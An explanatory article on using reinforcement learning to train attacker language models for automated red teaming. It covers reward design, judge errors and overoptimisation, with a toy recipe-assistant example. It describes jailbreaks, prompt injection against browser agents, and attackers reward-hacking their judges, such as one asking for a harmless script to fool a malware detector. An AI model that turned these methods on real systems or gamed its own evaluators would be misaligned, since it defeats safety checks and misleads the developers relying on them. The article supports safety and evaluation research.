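# Multi-objective rewards for reinforcement-learning attack generators: attack success, fluency, diversity and attribute control

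## How reinforcement learning trains a model to find another model's failures

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults before anyone else does. An attack on a language model is a piece of text, such as a question, a request, or a passage planted in a web page, that leads the model to an answer or action its developers ruled out. Developers still rely on people to write these attacks, but since 2022 they have also used a second language model to write some of them. They train this second model with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more probable when it earns a high numerical score (the reward) and less probable when it earns a low one.

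The attacker is a language model that learns to write test texts. The target is the model being tested, which responds to these texts. The judge is a classifier or language model that scores whether the target's response counts as a failure. The attacker earns reward for causing failures, as measured by the judge's score. Developers also want the texts to read naturally, differ from one another and keep to a chosen topic, style, meaning or length, so the reward usually has other parts too.

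### Why one failing text is not enough

A single failing text proves that a fault exists, and older search methods can often find one. Many of them use the target's internal gradients to alter an input piece by piece until the target misbehaves. The result is frequently a string of fragments that no ordinary user would type. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) was the first large use of the attacker–target–judge loop. The researchers wanted well-formed sentences, because these represent failures that users may actually meet, and varied ones, so that the tests would catch many kinds of failure. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues add that string search often needs access to the target's internals, uses many queries, and transfers poorly to new models. The strings can still do harm, because a malicious user does not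 care whether the text is readable, and Wallace and colleagues regard string search as a complement to their own method.

Developers also need many attacks to repair the target. In safety tuning, they train the target further on discovered attacks paired with acceptable answers, and a target that sees only a few attacks learns to resist only those few. Wallace and colleagues describe models that quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a small dataset and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), human testers find valuable examples but cannot supply the volume and diversity that such training needs. OpenAI therefore trained an attacker, also named GPT-Red, and used its attacks in training the production model GPT-5.6. The company keeps the attacker internal.

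OpenAI trained an attacker against the browser agent in its ChatGPT Atlas product (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). The attacker used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, web page or document that the agent processes for a user. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) set out to train a small attacker that could pursue any goal stated in ordinary language. Anthropic's Anvil also automates red teaming, though its development may not have involved reinforcement learning. It uses the Claude model to search autonomously for jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model past its safety rules (Skye and Eam, *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, 2026).

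### One training step

Suppose a company runs a recipe assistant and has told it to give every oven temperature in degrees Celsius. Any answer that gives a temperature in Fahrenheit is a failure. The company wants to find questions about bread that cause this failure.

The attacker is itself a language model, so it needs a prompt, which here might be "Write a question about baking bread." Perez and colleagues used one short instruction that opened a list of questions. Padmakumar and colleagues generated 36,220 different training prompts from the goal and from seeds produced by another model, such as concrete instances of that goal. In one set-up in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the beginnings of film reviews and let it add a few words.

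Given its prompt, the attacker writes a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many different questions. The company's software passes the question to the recipe assistant, then passes the assistant's answer to the judge.

The judge for this failure could be a few lines of code that check for a Fahrenheit temperature. Perez and colleagues give a similar example, a Python function that checks an answer for a social security number. Offensiveness is harder to reduce to a rule, so they trained a classifier to detect it. Padmakumar and colleagues wanted to train on goals that had no good detector yet, so they had one language model write a marking scheme for each goal and another grade the answers by it.

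In the last part of the step, a training algorithm adjusts the attacker's parameters. If the assistant answered in Fahrenheit, the adjustment makes this question, and others like it, a little more probable, while an answer in Celsius makes the question a little less probable. The cycle then repeats with a new prompt, though training usually handles many prompts and questions at once. In the basic version, the target does not change.

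Recent attackers can test an attack before submitting it. OpenAI's Atlas attacker can send a draft to a simulator, see how the browser agent would reason and act on it, and revise the draft several times. GPT-Red has a similar tool. GPT-Red's training procedure discards the trial runs and rewards only the attack it finally submits.

Training needs some early successes. If the attacker never makes the target fail, everything it writes earns the same score, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one text to another. Developers address this through their choice of starting point. Perez and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker on questions that had already caused failures. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) used a similar preliminary stage to weaken the attacker's tendency to refuse. Wallace and colleagues started with the strongest model they had at the time, GPT-5.5.

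### From a score to a change in probabilities

Hong and colleagues write the aim of the loop as an expected reward, which the training should make as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ R(y) ], where z ~ D, x ~ π(· | z), y ~ p(· | x)

Here z is a prompt from the collection D, π is the attacker, x is the text it writes, p is the target, y is the target's answer, and R(y) is the judge's score. E is the average over all of these random draws. Suppose the attacker asks only two questions, each half the time. One produces Fahrenheit in 10% of answers and the other in 60%, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. If the attacker starts asking the second question 80% of the time, the expected reward rises to 0.50.

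A real attacker can write an astronomical number of texts, and the developer cannot list their success rates. Nor can the algorithm follow the score backwards through the judge and the target to see which change of wording would have raised it. Perez and colleagues deliberately assumed no such access to either, so that their method would work with any judge and any target. The policy gradient avoids the problem, because it differentiates only the attacker's own probabilities. *Policy* is the reinforcement-learning word for the thing that chooses actions, in this case the attacker. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimator, which for whole texts becomes:

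g = average of [ ∇ log π(x | z) × A ]

The first factor is the direction in which to move the attacker's parameters to make text x more probable. The second, A, is the advantage, which measures how much better the text scored than the average used for comparison. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a larger advantage of either sign moves them further. The comparison matters because a score of 0.6 is good if the attacker usually gets 0.2 but poor if it usually gets 0.9.

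Another reason OpenAI gives for using reinforcement learning against browser agents is that the method can work with rare, delayed rewards. A successful attack may show its effect only after the agent has taken tens or hundreds of steps.

Two algorithms do most of this work. *Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, limits how far one update can go. It computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and clips that ratio to a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2; once a well-rewarded token has become 1.2 times as probable, the objective offers nothing for raising it further in that update. PPO commonly relies on a second trained network, the value function, to estimate the advantage, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO,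 which came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. The attacker writes several texts for the same prompt, and the group supplies its own standard of comparison:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four bread questions makes the recipe assistant fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful question gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. With three successes out of four, each success gets about +0.58 and the miss about −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all four questions succeed or all four miss, every difference from the mean is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

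Work on mathematical reasoning, where GRPO began, has produced small fixes for this last case. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, and *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Even with these fixes, when the reward is one score for the finished text, GRPO gives every token in that text the same advantage, including tokens that had no bearing on the failure.

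Hong and colleagues trained their attacker with PPO, Padmakumar and colleagues used GRPO, and Perez and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, an older algorithm related to PPO.

### Measuring success and variety

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks whose answers the judge counts as failures. Many judges return a probability, so evaluators have to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as a failure, and raising it never increases the ASR. The ASR also depends on which attacks are counted. Hong and colleagues count every text the attacker wrote during training. Padmakumar and colleagues have the trained attacker write new texts for prompts outside the training set, and report the rate for each goal separately.

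A looser measure, ASR@k, counts a goal as met if any of k attempts succeeds. If an attacker makes five attempts at each of ten goals and succeeds exactly once per goal, the ordinary ASR is 20% and the ASR@5 is 100%. It is not always clear which measure a published figure uses. In one comparison, Wallace and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of test cases where at least one attack succeeds, while OpenAI's announcement of the same system gives an average over all attempts.

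The most common measure of diversity is Self-BLEU. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words a sentence shares with a set of reference sentences. Self-BLEU takes the references from the attacker's own output, so a high score means that the texts repeat one another. Some papers report one minus the score, so that a high number means more diversity. Perez and colleagues compared each question with 1,000 others and kept the highest overlap, whereas Hong and colleagues averaged over runs of two to five words. Because of these differences, Self-BLEU values from different papers are seldom comparable.

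Embedding distance is meant to capture differences in meaning. A sentence-embedding model converts each text x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists:

d(x, x′) = 1 − φ(x) · φ(x′) / ( ‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖ )

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones lie nearer to 1. (Hong and colleagues print squared lengths in the denominator; the standard formula has plain ones.)

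Two questions show why researchers use both measures:

- How hot should the oven be for a white loaf?
- At what temperature do I bake plain bread?

The two questions have no words in common, so by word overlap they are completely different. But they ask for the same thing, and a good embedding model places them close together. Questions with similar wording can also differ in meaning. "Why did my loaf rise?" and "Why did my loaf sink?" share four of their five words but ask about opposite events.

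### The four demands

Attack success measures whether the target's answer is a failure. Fluency measures whether the attack text reads like something a person would write, and diversity measures how much it differs from the other texts in the collection. Attribute control requires the text to have a given property whether or not the attack succeeds. For the recipe assistant, the text must be about bread.

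A text can fail any one of the four demands while meeting the other three. Suppose the company's collection already contains the question "My cookbook is American. How hot should the oven be for its white loaf?", and the attacker adds the four texts below, with the results shown.

| New text | Success | Fluency | Diversity | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long should rye dough rest before I shape it? | no | yes | yes | yes |
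| loaf Ohio dial hot number crust which which | yes | no | yes | yes |
| My cookbook is American. How hot should the oven be for its brown loaf? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| I am roasting a chicken in a rented flat in Chicago. What do I set the oven to? | yes | yes | yes | no |

The rye question and the brown-loaf question illustrate a complaint in OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated attackers tend either to produce novel attacks that do not work or to repeat well-known strategies. The chicken question did find a fault that a developer would want to know about, but it does not help with the bread test. Padmakumar and colleagues worry about a more serious version of this problem, in which an attacker that learns from a general safety classifier may provoke only profanity, even though the classifier can recognise many other harms. The classifier's owner then learns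 little about those other harms.

Attribute control can include rules about what an attacker may change. Wallace and colleagues sometimes require an attack to fit the format of the tool response that carries it, or to stay under a length limit, and they give invalid attacks a reward of 0. For jailbreaks, they also reject texts that do not resemble a plausible user conversation, which is another way of requiring fluency.

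The expected reward given earlier covers only one of the four demands, because R(y) depends on the answer alone. Developers have to compute the other scores from the text itself and, for diversity, from the texts that came before it. They may also add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the attacker moves away from its original way of writing. The policy gradient uses only one advantage per text, so developers usually have to combine the separate scores into a single number, the composite reward. How they combine them determines what the attacker learns. If the company awarded one point for each "yes" in the table, the rye question would earn three points out of four, as many as any other row, even though it didn't make the recipe assistant fail.

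## Attack success as a reward, and how a judge is exploited

The judge's score is the attacker's only information about the target's answer, so if the judge makes systematic errors, the attacker will learn to exploit them.

### Forms of the success score

The simplest reward is a classifier's probability of failure, which *Active Attacks* (2025) uses unchanged. Perez and colleagues used −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, and *No Offense Taken* (2023) used three times that amount. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, used the classifier's logit, which is log(p / (1 − p)) for a two-class classifier. A developer can also give a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, and some language-model judges already return a plain yes or no.

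None of these scores falls when p rises, but the same rise in p can increase them by different amounts. The table shows how much each reward increases when p rises by 0.09 at three points on the scale, using natural logarithms and a threshold of 0.5.

| Reward | p from 0.10 to 0.19 | p from 0.45 to 0.54 | p from 0.90 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.30 |
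| log(p / (1 − p)) | 0.75 | 0.36 | 2.40 |
| 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a reward of −log(1 − p), raising the classifier's probability p from 0.90 to 0.99 adds slightly more reward than raising it from 0.10 to 0.90 (2.30 against 2.20). Training therefore strongly favours texts that make the classifier almost certain. This helps if the classifier is most certain about the most flagrant failures, but it is risky if the classifier's confidence is unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work that found safety classifiers overconfident, especially on answers to jailbreaks.

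The effect of transforming the judge's score also depends on the RL algorithm. Suppose the attacker writes four texts for one prompt and the judge's probabilities are 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. With p as the reward, GRPO gives the last two texts advantages of +0.78 and +1.04. With −log(1 − p), they get +0.22 and +1.54, so the last text gets most of the positive advantage. If a group contains only two different scores, the transform has no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

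The factor of three in *No Offense Taken* gives attack success more weight relative to the KL penalty, without changing which text earns the highest success reward. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies from 42% to 69% in that experiment, but without a comparison run that used the plain probability as the reward, it is unclear how much the logarithm contributed.

A yes/no reward removes the incentive to polish an attack that already works, but it also gives no credit for near misses. *Auto-RT* (2025) describes how training drifts towards the other terms in the reward when the target is so well defended that the judge marks almost every answer safe. To counter this, it weakens a copy of the target with toxic training data and also rewards attacks that succeed on the copy. The generator then earns rewards more often, but an attack that works only on the weakened copy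 is not evidence that the real target is vulnerable.

The choice of success threshold involves a similar trade-off. The language-model judges in *PandaGuard* (2025), a system for evaluating attacks, rate answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. Used as a training reward, this rule would exclude half-compliant answers, but it would leave the attacker with very few successes early in training.

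A question written for each goal checks whether the failure is the one the developer asked for, which a general safety classifier does not do. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds goal-specific criteria into the reward, and Padmakumar and colleagues turned each goal into five yes/no questions.

### Finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target

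Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. For an attack generator, that means finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. A little algebra shows when an imperfect judge leads to it. Let s(x) be the share of the target's answers to text x that are real failures. Let f(x) be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that it marks as failures, and g(x) its false-negative rate, the share of real failures that it misses. With a yes/no reward, text x earns on average

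s(x) × (1 − g(x)) + (1 − s(x)) × f(x)

If the two error rates are the same for every text, this simplifies to f + (1 − f − g) × s(x), and the texts keep their true order as long as f and g add up to less than 1. With f at 10% and g at 7%, a text that really succeeds 30% of the time gets a reward of 0.35, and one that succeeds 10% of the time gets 0.18. The errors shrink the difference a little, but training still favors the more successful text. Errors that depend on the text can reverse the order. If the attacker finds a question that the target always answers acceptably, but the judge marks 60% of those answers as failures, that question gets a reward of 0.60, which is higher than the reward for either of the real attacks.

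The target writes the answer that the judge scores, but the attacker can steer the target towards answers that the judge misclassifies. Some judges, including the classifier of Perez and colleagues, also take the attack text as input.

The recipe assistant, which must give every oven temperature in Celsius, can illustrate three cases that need different repairs:

- **False positive.** The attacker asks about an oven whose model number is 450F. The assistant correctly recommends 220 °C for "your 450F", and a judge that searches for a number followed by F reports a failure.
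- **Trivial success.** The attacker asks the assistant to repeat the sentence "My grandmother baked at 400 °F." The answer does contain a Fahrenheit temperature, so the judge has applied its rule correctly, but the company has learned nothing about the advice its assistant gives.
- **Fit to one judge.** The attacker asks about gas ovens and the assistant answers "220 °C, or gas mark 7". One judge counts any second unit as a failure and another counts only Fahrenheit. The attack succeeds or fails depending on which judge the company happened to choose.

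In 2023, Casper and colleagues reported false positives in an attempt to make a version of GPT-3 produce false statements. As a control, they trained judges on CREAK, an existing set of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false, and then trained attackers against those judges. The judges classified 61% of GPT-3's ordinary output as false, and 95% of its output in response to the finished attacks. Yet the researchers saw no tendency towards untruth in the responses to the attacks. Much of that output was toxic text about violent events that was not presented as true or false. The judges had no category for such text because CREAK has only two labels.

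The researchers then paid people to label 20,000 of GPT-3's statements as true, false or neither by common knowledge. Judges trained on these labels did worse in validation, recognising only 44% of their false statements, compared with 75% for the CREAK judges on theirs. But attackers trained against the new judges elicited political text that resembled misinformation, and the share classified as false rose from 30% to 74%. Casper and colleagues conclude that the third label made the judge harder to exploit. Judges trained on labels from ChatGPT instead of people were easy to exploit again.

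Casper and colleagues show convincingly that the CREAK judges failed, but their evidence that the replacement judges succeeded is weaker. The 74% figure comes from the new judges themselves, and many of the printed answers are incoherent fragments. The training labels also included almost no false statements about politics. Casper and colleagues infer that the new judges generalised well to this subject, but the judges may equally have been making an error there that nobody noticed.

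The choice of judge can also change which target looks weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an older test of one jailbreak on two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. Attackers trained with these two judges would learn quite different things.

### How often judges are wrong

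*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges used as training rewards, reports error rates for a weak language-model judge, measured against a panel of frontier models. The judge had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical marking schemes, and 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. On the harder half of a set of disputed items, 18 judges had balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on the two classes, where guessing scores 50%) ranging from 56% to 85%.

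When a well-defended target rarely fails, even a 10% false-positive rate can make most of the rewards wrong. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce only 20 real failures. A judge with the medical error rates would mark about 19 of those as failures, along with about 101 acceptable answers, so five out of six rewards would be mistakes. The attacker would then have far more opportunity to learn about the judge than about the target.

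A judge can wrongly accept a reply that has almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges of question-answering with replies containing only punctuation, and GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of them. These judges checked for correct answers, not harm, so the percentage does not carry over to safety judges.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automated safety judges with human raters. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, collected answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and had people rate 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless (the printed percentages are reversed). The researchers then balanced the sample and tested four other judges on it. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because their scores barely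 separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

The paper's title is a little stronger than the experiment can support. People rated only answers that a first judge had flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Accuracy on all answers would certainly be higher. For a reward, though, the flagged answers are what matter, because they are the ones that change the attacker.

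The same experiment shows that false positives can inflate reported success rates. The researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of each request and keeps the one the judge scores highest. False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers and the errors are independent, 100 attempts at each goal give an ASR@100 of 87%, even against a target that never gives a harmful answer. The researchers therefore advise collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first.

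### Overoptimisation

Error rates measured before training understate the problem, because training changes the texts that the judge receives. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the measured score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in models trained to write answers that people prefer. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a large reward model (a network that scores answers), which they called the gold model, as the measure of true quality. They used the gold model's preferences to train smaller proxy models, then trained a language model to score well with a proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

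The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back where it started at about 148. All that time the proxy score may be climbing. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, reached better gold scores.

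Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never decline. A decline therefore means that the noise has a different distribution or that the proxy fails in another way, for instance on unusual texts that optimisation produces. The KL penalty did not prevent the decline in their experiments. It acted like early stopping and gave no better gold score for a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

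Later work found similar curves in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the true gain cannot exceed

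σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm of 2pM, further divergence cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it slowly. Increasing 2pM from a thousand to a million only doubles the useful divergence, from about 7 to 14. Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, fitted this form closely.

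These curves describe models that write the judged text themselves, so their constants do not apply to attack generators. Something similar can happen when the judge is a language model with a marking scheme. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, during one training run with a weak medical judge, the share of errors among criteria newly marked as satisfied grew from 39% to 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the closest equivalent to a curve for attacks. As its attack searches went on, the harm that people saw in the flagged answers stayed roughly level, and the judges' scores did not rise consistently. The attacks stalled rather than following the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found.

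### One attacker, many goals

In a study published in April 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues compared a judge with many questions to a single fixed detector. Their attacker was Qwen3-8B, a safety-trained model with eight billion parameters. They took goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models, which supplies a detector for each kind of failure. They used fifteen goals for training, most of which concerned offensive content such as insults, threats and profanity. The six held-out goals concerned code and computer terminals, and included malware, raw terminal control sequences, and code that imports nonexistent packages.

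Qwen3-235B wrote the five yes/no questions for each training goal. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with the target itself as the judge that answered these questions during training, and the target was usually the better choice. An attack earned 1.0 if the judge rated it successful and 0 if it did not, while output from which the software could not extract an attack earned −0.2. The researchers tried three targets. They kept garak's detectors out of training and used them for the held-out goals.

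| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Best attacker on validation | Best attacker trained against Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, training goals | 33.89% | 85% | not stated |
| ASR, held-out goals | 20.87% | 29.35% | 37.8% |

The gains on the held-out goals are more persuasive because a different kind of judge measured them. On the training goals, Qwen3-235B did the final scoring with the same questions that had supplied the reward, so any flaw in those questions would raise both the reward and the reported 85%. Success fell from 85% on the training goals to 29.35% on the held-out goals because the goals were new, the detectors were stricter in some respects, and for some goals the prompts had drifted so far from what the detector checked for that it could not register any attack. For some held-out goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then declined, which the researchers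 interpret as overfitting to the training goals.

They report no significant reward hacking in the attackers trained on many goals, and credit the detailed prompts and varied questions. Reward hacking did occur in their earlier experiments, which trained an attacker on one goal with garak's detector as the reward. If the attacker's prompt contained an example attack, the attacker sometimes repeated it. For malware, the attacker learned to ask for an unspecified script for security purposes. The detector checked only whether the answer contained code, so a harmless script counted as malware. This is a trivial success in the sense above, and a more accurate code detector would have reinforced it just as strongly.

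The comparison makes it plausible that varied questions help, but it cannot isolate their effect because the two set-ups differed in the number of goals, the prompts and the type of judge. Every result comes from a single run. The researchers looked for hacking by reading examples and give no count. They found errors in both directions. Some targets refused the exact request but supplied related code, and some "failed" attacks produced answers containing code that the detector had missed.

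The final experiment added a diversity reward, weighted equally with attack success. The researchers generated reference attacks with the untrained model and rewarded new attacks for having a low average cosine similarity to them. In one configuration, success fell slightly on the training goals but rose on the held-out goals, and the successful attacks became more varied. In the configuration that had worked best without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded, even on its training goals.

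The researchers could not explain the collapse but suggest that tuning might prevent it. The size of the rewards may have contributed. Their appendix lists a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack in these runs, while the main text gives 1.0. A similarity score could easily outweigh a reward of 0.2. But the appendix lists the same 0.2 for the run that went well, so the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

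### Second judges, ensembles and human audits

A common safeguard is to score the finished attacks with a judge that was not used in training. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) acknowledges the risk of reward hacking, and its researchers checked their attacker with a separate GPT-4o judge and with people, who largely agreed with the automated scores. This catches attacks that fit only the training judge, but it still passes trivial successes if the second judge uses the same rule as the first.

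A second judge is more informative during training than at the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes marking the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores indicates hacking. The gap at any one step may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but constant leniency cannot make the gap grow. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three frontier models as the reference and requires them to be unanimous. The training judge and the reference models use the same marking scheme, so comparing them isolates the training judge's errors but cannot reveal faults in the scheme. Such faults can be large. *Checking the Checkers* reports that with a strong training judge, wrongly marked criteria did not increase, yet judges without the marking scheme still preferred the untrained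 model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

The stronger judge may also share the weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained against a judge that reasons before it answers. With enough training, it learned patterns that also earned undeserved high scores from stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A developer comparing the two judges' scores would have seen both rise, which would have looked like real progress. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) adds that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on how its prompt is worded, so a developer who changes only the judge model leaves the prompt untested as a source of error.

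Ensembles average several judges or take a vote, and they work when the judges make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. But the CREAK judge in the experiment by Casper and colleagues was an ensemble of five classifiers, all trained on the same data with the same two labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges from different developers also tended to make the same mistakes. On answers that every other judge got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell far below its usual level, in one case to 17%. If the judges had erred independently, it would have stayed about the same. On some goals, the judges were almost unanimous but still disagreed with people.

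Human audits can find errors that all the automated judges share, but only in the answers people look at. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated only flagged answers, so they could not find failures that the first judge had missed. Perez and colleagues consider missed failures worse than false alarms and suggest lowering the threshold for flagging an answer, though this gives people more false alarms to read. People also disagree with each other. Casper and colleagues assigned two annotators to each statement, and the two gave the same label only 60.5% of the time. Some questions need an expert. Padmakumar and colleagues found that people who are not security specialists would struggle to decide how dangerous partly compliant code was.

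Researchers have also begun to automate the audit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit the reward and another to recognise the exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study when training exploits them. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar experiment with eight planted biases. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six runs. The other two went unexploited, so a judge can have a defect that a given training run never exploits. However, the researchers already knew of these biases, and a safety judge's real defects may be harder to recognise.

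## Fluency and closeness to ordinary language

Fluency sounds like a single quality, but researchers measure it in three ways that can disagree.

### Three measures of fluency

The first measure is perplexity, which records how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. The second measure is the verdict of a classifier trained to tell ordinary sentences from gibberish. The third is the attacker's closeness to the reference model, the frozen copy of the attacker from before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

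D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) × log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

The recipe assistant's bread questions show how these measures can disagree. "Bake the bread" repeated thirty times has very low perplexity, because a language model can predict every word after a few repeats, but a gibberish classifier should reject it. "Does spelt levain sulk in a Shetland larder?" is a sound English sentence that a keen baker might write, but its perplexity would be high because a language model would give most of its words a low probability. "How hot should the oven be for a white loaf?" passes both tests, but an attacker that writes it every time is far from its reference model. If the reference model writes it once in 10,000 texts, the divergence is log 10,000, or about 9.2. Perplexity and the classifier don't reflect this repetition because they score one text at a time, while the divergence is calculated over everything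 the attacker writes.

### What the KL penalty aims at

Hong and colleagues give the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the attacker and a reference model. Training can apply this penalty to each text separately. In *DiveR-CT*, a later attack generator, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) define the penalty for text x as β × log(π(x) / π_ref(x)), where π(x) and π_ref(x) are the probabilities that the attacker and the reference model generate x. The penalty lowers the reward for texts that the attacker is more likely to generate than the reference model is, and slightly raises it for texts that the attacker is less likely to generate.

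The objective has an exact optimum. Let R(x) be the average reward for text x over the target's possible answers. For one attacker prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) R(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

Since R(x) equals β × log exp(R(x)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / [ π_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β) ] )

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

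π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence D is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The best attacker is therefore π*, the reference model's distribution with each text reweighted by an exponential of its reward.

Suppose the reference model's texts for the recipe assistant fall into three families. Ordinary bread questions make up 90% and never succeed. Questions that mention an American cookbook make up 9% and receive a reward of 0.8. Garbled strings of baking words make up 1% and receive a reward of 0.9. The table gives each family's share at the optimum.

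| | Ordinary questions | Cookbook questions | Garbled strings | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.08 |
| β = 0.5 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.29 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.3% | 77% | 23% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | almost 0% | 6% | 94% | 0.89 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 adds only 0.07 to the average reward but turns nearly all the output into garbled strings. This happens because a difference in reward multiplies the odds between two families by exp(difference/β). Garbled strings start out one-ninth as likely as cookbook questions, but their extra 0.1 of reward makes them more likely once β drops below about 0.046.

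The single coefficient β thus controls success, fluency and diversity together, and there may be no value that suits all three. In this example, the developer needs a β of at least about 0.45 to keep garbled strings below 5%, but at 0.45 roughly 60% of the texts are questions that never succeed.

### When the reference model is a poor attacker

Hong and colleagues object to a strong penalty because it makes the attacker imitate the reference model closely, which is a handicap if the reference model is bad at finding failures. The formula supports this objection. If the reference model wrote the two successful families a tenth as often, at 0.9% and 0.1%, and β stayed at 0.5, the optimal attacker would write them only about 5% of the time, compared with 36% before.

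In their film-review experiment, they trained attackers with several values of β. Higher values made the texts more varied but less successful, and no value made them both varied and successful. Their reference model was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which was small even then, so the result is better evidence about penalties tied to weak language models than about penalties in general.

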